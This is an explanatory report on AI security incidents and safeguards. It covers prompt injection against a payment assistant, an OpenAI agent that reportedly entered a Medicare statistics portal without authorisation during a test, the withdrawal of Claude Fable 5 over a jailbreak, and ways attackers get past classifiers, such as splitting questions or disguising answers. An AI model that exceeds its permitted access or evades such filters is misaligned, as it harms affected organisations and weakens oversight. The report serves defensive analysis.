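The trials must also be independent. If the software stores the model's answer and returns it each time, 300 replays amount to one trial. If a team tests 30 different emails ten times each, in the worst case each email either always works or never does, which leaves only 30 informative trials and an upper bound of nearly 10%.

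The bound also rests on a more basic assumption, that future attacks will resemble the ones tested. It applies only to the emails the team replayed, under the conditions of the test. If an attacker rewrites the email, the new wording has its own success rate, which could be 40% even after 300 clean replays of the old one, and another 3,000 replays of the old email would not reveal this. CAISI's tests showed that newly written attacks can succeed much more often than existing ones.

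The team therefore needs people to look for new ways around the fix. It also needs to check that the assistant still handles ordinary work, because an assistant that rejected every invoice would pass all 300 trials. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend running a permanent set of tests, containing both attacks and normal tasks, after every change.

### Closing the incident

Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with written criteria for ending it. The payment team might require that the new tests pass, that 30 days go by without anyone finding an unexplained change of account, and that the company has dealt with the stolen money. The team could then restore the assistant's functions one at a time.

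A month without incidents is weak evidence if nobody attacked during it. The team should count attempted injections as well as successful ones, and could send the assistant test emails throughout the month. In the 3/*n* calculation, *n* can then be the number of attacks rather than days.

Investigators may never find a single cause, because training data, the system prompt and retrieved emails can all contribute to a bad output. Microsoft advises against delaying the response until the cause is certain. CoSAI recommends reviewing the incident within one to two weeks of its resolution to find weaknesses in the system rather than assign blame.

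### Who must be told, and when

The company should first call its bank, which may still be able to stop the transfers, and then the three suppliers. Its legal duties depend on what the attacker reached and what business the company is in. If the attack exposed personal data, the EU's data protection law generally gives the company 72 hours to notify the regulator. CoSAI notes that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws. EU financial firms must report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The law firm A&O Shearman says they need an additional report under the EU AI Act only when an incident affects fundamental rights, as a discriminatory loan decision would.

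The AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, according to Latham & Watkins. Jones Walker give deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the severity and type of incident. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

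The payment assistant is probably not high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* says that classification depends on the system's intended purpose and lists the main high-risk areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Paying suppliers is not on the list. The CV-scoring tool that David C described would probably qualify, even if a recruiter approved its decisions.

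The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The EU then amended the Act, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, obligations for high-risk uses such as employment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already in service by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, although it is unclear how this applies to public authorities.

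Article 73 is one of the high-risk obligations, so its reporting duty most likely starts on the same dates. This is open to some dispute because the article is in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements for high-risk systems. Companies should also check that any guidance they use reflects the change in dates. Meghnagi and colleagues, writing after the change, still describe the duty as part of a framework that takes effect in 2026.

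Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the 2026 changes did not postpone it. Merely using such a model does not place the duty on the payment company.

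The phrase "without undue delay" sets no number of days, and providers may not always know whether an event qualifies. Hennis (2026) claims in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a news item from a training firm, that OpenAI filed a report the Act may not have required. If so, filing carried little legal risk, since the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

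As enacted, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law covers few events, including injuries caused by a loss of control over a model and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the payment fraud would not qualify.

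| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Status after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Probably starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Applies now |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Unaffected by the EU changes |

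### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

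Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the Australian government released in November. The times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, about 4–5 am | |
| OpenAI documents the incident internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September, 2:42 am | At least 29 days |
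| Agency staff find the email | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 35.5 hours |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 pm | About 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, which was possible only because it had kept records for at least several weeks. According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI had some reason to check first, since a vague or mistaken report wastes the recipient's time. But the agent had found a weakness that other people could also have used, and the portal stayed online throughout. An early message could have separated what OpenAI knew from what it only suspected, as Microsoft advises.

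OpenAI has since accepted this. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and the company's response. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

The way OpenAI labelled and addressed its email may have added to the delay. The email reported a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public, which the agency's security team checked once a day. The team then spent a weekend and two working days confirming the weakness before it took the portal offline. Microsoft's 60-minute target would not have covered this delay, because it is measured only from when somebody declares an incident.

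The AI-specific laws would not have guaranteed an earlier warning either. Under Article 55 and SB 53, developers report to public authorities in Europe and California, and neither law requires them to tell the organisation whose system their agent entered. Based on the public facts, the breach injured nobody, so it probably also falls outside SB 53. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

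## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, and how was it restored?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. The model had been on the market for three days. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep those abilities from the public, so bypassing them could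 be far more serious than jailbreaking a weaker model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern Time | Anthropic receives the government's order |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops responding to a developer's test script |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
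| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Willison (2026) reports the cut-off time in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, using a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute until it failed.

The US lifted the controls with conditions, which Anthropic agreed to. The company must look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity, according to a Reuters account of US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, published in The Straits Times as *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

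### Why everyone lost access

The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department was using its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a congressional letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). In practice, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use the models.

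Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Boston connects from an American address. Anthropic would have needed identity documents from every user, but the order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

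Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need their own nationality checks. A company with such checks could have kept the model available to US citizens.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Decoder cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other technology executives took their concerns to senior officials, and that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily.

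The government's technical case is known mostly second-hand. Anthropic said the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the national security concern. Fortune (2026) reports that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities and rejected Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same. When the controls ended, Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He did not explain in the post what the analysis had found. At a later House hearing, Kessler, a Commerce Department official, would neither confirm nor deny a press report about Jassy's role, according to S&P Global.

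Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one specific behaviour rather than the wide range of harmful ones that a universal jailbreak would. Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could match what Fable 5 had done. Many, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

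If these tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. But those outputs don't show whether the same bypass would have worked on a flaw that only Mythos 5 could find, because a flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit is too easy to test this. The government may have worried that it would, though it has not said so publicly.

Anthropic says everything the technique unlocked was routine defensive work that its filters blocked only as a precaution. But the list of uses that Anthropic published after the model's return puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. By that standard, a safeguard failed in the one case where the model wrote exploit code, even if the code was harmless in practice.

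Outsiders have examined parts of the question:

- **Katie Moussouris**, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report. She told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask. She has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, but Fortune (2026) notes that she reviewed the report at Anthropic's request.
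- **The UK AI Security Institute** found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and extended it to longer tasks by agents within days. This comes from Anthropic's own documentation for the model, as summarised in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a US think tank. The summary doesn't call the jailbreak universal, so it is compatible with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal one.
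- **CAISI** tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.
- **FAR.AI**, a non-profit that also tests models for their developers, ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

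FAR.AI published its results on 29 July, after the fix, and counted an attack only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. The results therefore can't settle how serious a narrow jailbreak was in June. They also don't prove that Fable 5 has no universal jailbreak. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that somebody had found one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also scored zero. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive. A separate test with automated attacks, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), covered 7,826 harmful aims and found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks but not all.

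Only Moussouris's review deals directly with the Amazon report. On the public evidence, Anthropic probably has the better case about what the researchers obtained. It is still unknown whether the technique could have produced anything worse.

### The new classifier and its cost

Fable 5 already had several classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous cybersecurity requests and outputs and block them. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless as well. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should then unlock only requests in the margin, which are probably harmless.

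To fix the bypass, Anthropic trained an improved classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic built the filter and measured the 99% detection rate itself, for one technique. It does not give the number of attempts or say whether it varied the wording.

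Opus 4.8 was also among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. If the new classifier blocks a user's request, the user may still get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards block it. This makes sense if the aim is to protect abilities that only Fable 5 has, but it would make little sense if the outputs in Amazon's report were themselves dangerous.

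Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, but gives no false positive rate. Even an increase of one percentage point would divert another 10,000 of every million harmless requests to a weaker model, which still answers them.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already found Fable 5 too restrictive at its first release. Within days of its return, some complained of tighter limits on coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. These complaints show that the restrictions made the model noticeably less useful, but not by how much. The biology refusals may have had another cause, since the new classifier targeted cybersecurity. Anthropic has promised to refine the classifier to reduce false positives.

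### Was it a security incident?

Under the NIST definition, the Amazon finding looks more like a vulnerability than an incident, because there is no public evidence that anyone used it against a real system. As with EchoLeak, an official could still have called it an imminent threat.

The government treated the bypass as a severe incident and, in line with Microsoft's rule, put containment before investigation. If the bypass had unlocked most of Mythos 5's abilities, waiting two weeks for an analysis could have been disastrous.

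However, the containment measure was unusually broad. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. CNAS lists narrower responses, such as fixing the particular jailbreak or limiting access to users with verified identities. Anthropic could also have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it built the new classifier.

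Anthropic argues that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. This is a good argument against treating any jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal, but a weaker one against a rule that covers only models with unusually dangerous hidden abilities. Anthropic itself describes the model behind Fable 5 in those terms.

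Nobody knows whether the withdrawal prevented any attacks, because there is no way to see what would have happened if the model had stayed available. It is also unclear whether another company would have been treated the same way. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. CNAS says the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, so there is no earlier decision to compare this one with.

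The case shows how much the response to an incident can depend on how severe people judge it to be. Moussouris saw ordinary defensive work in the Amazon report, while officials saw a threat to national security. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed such a scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

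- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

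The sum gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been serious. Today it would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

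The same rule would largely decide the Amazon case. If the assessor accepts Anthropic's tests and rates only the outputs in the report, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. If the assessor thinks the technique could also find flaws that other models miss, the gain is above zero and the other three scores count. With the scale, the two sides would have seen where they disagreed, but would still have needed to test the technique on harder targets.

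Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but warn that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. They want an independent organisation to grade reports and coordinate fixes. They also praise Anthropic's new channel for reporting Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks, which accepts reports from anyone without a confidentiality agreement but doesn't pay for them.

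CNAS made its own proposal four days before Anthropic's, under which government agencies would reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members. The three proposals overlap considerably:

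| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Effort needed for an attack | Ease of weaponisation | | Ease of deployment |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
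| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | | Depth | |

The forum's framework scores each item from zero to three and, like Anthropic's draft, gives the most weight to capability gain. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents strikingly similar, but the publication could not confirm that one came from the other. A zero in the forum's framework means that the developer should handle the jailbreak through ordinary policies and security ratings, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

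The forum is taking comments on the revised proposal until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. As of early December, the industry has no agreed standard.

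## How do output filters work?

The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 judges the meaning of a request or an answer. Many other output filters are more mechanical and make an output safe for the program that receives it. Each kind of filter misses things that the other catches. For example, a mechanical filter could pass a correctly formatted payment proposal that sends money to a thief, or a paragraph of plain text that explains how to make a nerve agent.

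### Making an output safe for the next program

Suppose the payment assistant's invoice summaries appear on a web page that the finance staff use. A browser treats text between angle brackets as instructions for building the page. If the assistant copies code from an email into its summary, the browser may run that code with the employee's access. Encoding prevents this by replacing special characters, such as angle brackets, with sequences that the browser displays as the original characters but doesn't treat as instructions.

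The right encoding depends on the destination. A spreadsheet treats a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so a payment reference that is harmless on the web page could run as a formula when somebody exports the day's payments. For a database, parameterised queries serve the same purpose as encoding. The developer therefore has to encode the text each time it enters another program, rather than once when the model produces it.

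A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. The payment program might accept a payee, an account number, a currency and an amount above zero, and reject anything else. Some software also restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output must fit the schema. The program can also check European account numbers (IBANs), which contain two check digits chosen so that rearranging the number and dividing it by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. This check catches nearly all misread digits, but the thief's account number passes because it belongs to a real account.

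Links need separate treatment because a web address can carry text, and a browser usually requests an image's address as soon as the page opens. A manipulated summary could therefore send a supplier's details to an outside server without anyone clicking. This kind of leak made EchoLeak serious. A filter can remove every link and image, or keep only those that point to approved sites.

The payment program can also limit the values it accepts from the model. The strictest limit is to take account numbers only from the supplier records, but limits on amounts also help. The three fraudulent transfers came to €48,000, so at least one was for €16,000 or more, and a rule that holds payments above €15,000 for approval would have stopped it. All three went to the same account, so a daily limit of €20,000 for any new account would have capped the loss at that amount. These rules belong in the payment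 program's code, because an injected instruction can override a rule in the system prompt.

Rule-based checks take almost no compute, and an engineer can state exactly what they let through. But they can't determine whether a supplier really sent an invoice or whether an answer is dangerous to its reader.

### From a written policy to a decision

A filter that judges meaning is usually a classifier, which gives each text a score. Building one starts with a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic developed against jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy for these filters, called a constitution, lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.

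Adding training examples based on the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%. A classifier that can't recognise ordinary chemistry as harmless needs a high threshold to avoid flagging it, and the high threshold makes it miss more attacks.

The developer next needs examples labelled as harmful or acceptable. People can label real conversations, but Anthropic's team generated most of its examples with a model trained to help with any request, which wrote questions for every category with both harmful and harmless answers. The team removed stray refusals, then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. It added harmless text from contractors rather than from customers. The team also used attacks invented by a model for an early prototype, but left them out of a later version because the supposedly benign examples among them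 were too close to the harmful categories.

Training adjusts the classifier until harmful examples score close to 1 and acceptable ones close to 0. The developer then picks a threshold above which the filter acts. For example, a manipulated payment proposal might score 0.7, a genuine change of bank details 0.6 and a routine invoice 0.1. With a threshold of 0.65, the filter flags only the manipulated proposal. At 0.5 it also flags the genuine change, and at 0.8 it misses the manipulated proposal.

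In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless text overlap, so any threshold will misclassify some of it. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

Finally, the developer decides what happens to a flagged output:

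- **Block it.** This is the safest action for dangerous text, and the most annoying when the filter is wrong.
- **Rewrite it.** A filter can delete a customer's phone number from a letter. Rewriting a payment proposal is riskier, because the result may be a payment that nobody intended.
- **Send the request to a weaker model.** Fable 5 does this with Opus 4.8, but it is a poor response to prompt injection, which a weaker model may resist less well.
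- **Escalate it to a person.** The proposal waits until somebody has looked at it.

OWASP advises basing the response on the confidence of the detection, the type of threat and the possible damage. When confidence is low or the damage would be negligible, logging the output may be enough. A developer can also set two thresholds, so that a clerk checks payment proposals with medium scores and the program blocks those with high scores.

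### Checking an answer while the model writes it

A chatbot usually displays its answer as the model produces it. A filter that checks only the finished answer can judge all of it, but the user has to wait. A streaming filter scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold.

Let *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ be the tokens so far, and let *y* = 1 mean that the complete answer is harmful. The classifier estimates

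*p*ₖ = P(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ).

An answer can't resume once the filter stops it, so the outcome depends on the highest score the answer reaches at any point, rather than on its last score. A single false alarm is enough to cut off a long, harmless answer.

Training such a filter is awkward because each label describes a whole conversation. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The shared paragraph counts as harmful in one example and acceptable in the other, so ordinary training pushes its score towards 0.5.

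Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two remedies from Anthropic's later work. They average the raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger the filter. They also weight each position during training by

*w*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where *z*ₖ is the averaged raw score at that position, positive for "harmful" and negative for "harmless". A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training then barely penalises the classifier for giving the harmless opening a low score, but penalises a confident false alarm heavily.

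A streaming filter can also act too late. Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on 10,000 outputs from attacks on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the filters blocked 96.7% of them. But 117 of the blocked answers (1.17% of all the attacks) would have shown a user harmful information before the cut-off. In a separate test, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and the testers at first mistook the result for a successful jailbreak.

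The payment assistant doesn't need to stream its output, because a program can't act on half a payment proposal. The filter can therefore wait for the complete proposal.

### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to check prompts to the model and another to check its answers. In their prototype, the classifiers and the model they guarded were all versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning one technique that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

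To grade the answers, the team had an unrestricted model answer the same questions and turned its main points into a marking scheme. A jailbroken answer counted as a success if another model gave it at least half the unrestricted model's score. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. No report matched the unrestricted model's full detail on more than five questions.

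The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

Willison criticised the goal of the contest in February 2025, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with nearly every step. Their simplified model assumes a 95% chance of completing each step with full answers and 50% with half-detailed ones. If the filters let full detail through 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, the average chance per step is

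0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing all of them falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). The argument works for someone who needs help throughout and can't correct mistakes. It offers little reassurance about an expert stuck on one step, for whom Willison's objection holds.

The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested it on machine-generated jailbreaks against the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

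| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in 5,000 real conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

The increase in refusals amounted to about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The cost is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices. Chemists would have noticed the filters much more than other users, because the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions.

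Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the contest against three sets of defences. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's own safety training alone, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the safety training and the input classifier. The rates are low partly because many contestants had disguised their questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

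In February 2025 Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for a week, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told people when an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the week. It still showed that a universal jailbreak could exist even though nobody had found one in the first contest.

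### Why the filter should see the prompt as well

A filter that checks only the model's answer can't detect harm that depends on the question. For example, "Use the second one, but twice as much" is harmless in most conversations but alarming after a question about poisons.

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could evade classifiers by splitting up a forbidden question so that the input classifier did not recognise it, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier did not flag it. Such tricks often make the answers worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on the hardest GPQA questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Because the loss varied, attackers could probably find disguises that worsen the answers less.

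The team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then rechecks the whole conversation as the answer grows. The payment company could similarly give its filter the supplier's email along with the proposal, which would show where the new account number came from.

Reading the whole conversation with a capable classifier cost 50% more than the older design. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a better one. Because the cheap classifier doesn't block anything itself, it can afford many false alarms. If the better classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the cheap one costs about 1/3 of a unit, and about 10% of conversations reach the second stage. The average cost is

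1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so the final system replaces it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while generating text. For a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the probe adds almost no computation and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, average computation falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the cascade's.

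For those suspicious conversations, the final score combines both stages:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts tend to make different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 old jailbreak attempts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the guarded model, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did.

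Paid attackers then tested each design. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Computing use is relative to the older classifier system, not to the guarded model. The results date from January 2026.

| Design | Guarded model | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
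|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the older system still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final one would add less than 1%, though Cunningham and colleagues do not give that figure.

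The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a December 2025 trial on real traffic and includes any dangerous requests the filter correctly flagged, so it isn't strictly a false positive rate.

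The evidence of better protection is even weaker because it rests on very few successful attacks. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The same calculation gives 21% for the exchange classifier and 5% for the cascade. These percentages assume that every query is an independent attempt. The guarded models also differed between the tests, and the team changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two designs. The exchange classifier is probably harder to defeat, but these figures don't show by how much.

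Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Attackers found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

Although outsiders carried out the attacks, Anthropic chose the questions, set the grading rules and counted the results. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but don't report those results separately. FAR.AI's independent test of Fable 5 in July 2026 measured the whole product, including the model's own refusals, so it can't show how much the filters contributed. None of these studies measured how well the filters stop instructions injected into an email from redirecting a payment.

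### Guard models that read the policy at run time

To change what its classifiers block, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains them. A small company may have neither the data nor the staff for this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an alternative, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. The developer supplies a written policy and the text to check, which can be a user's message, an answer or a whole conversation. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then gives a label. To change the filter, the developer only has to edit the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, produced with an organisation called ROOST, explains how to write a policy.

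OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (October 2025) reports how well the models classified text in OpenAI's own tests. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are bad, and is high only if both are high.

| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
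|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
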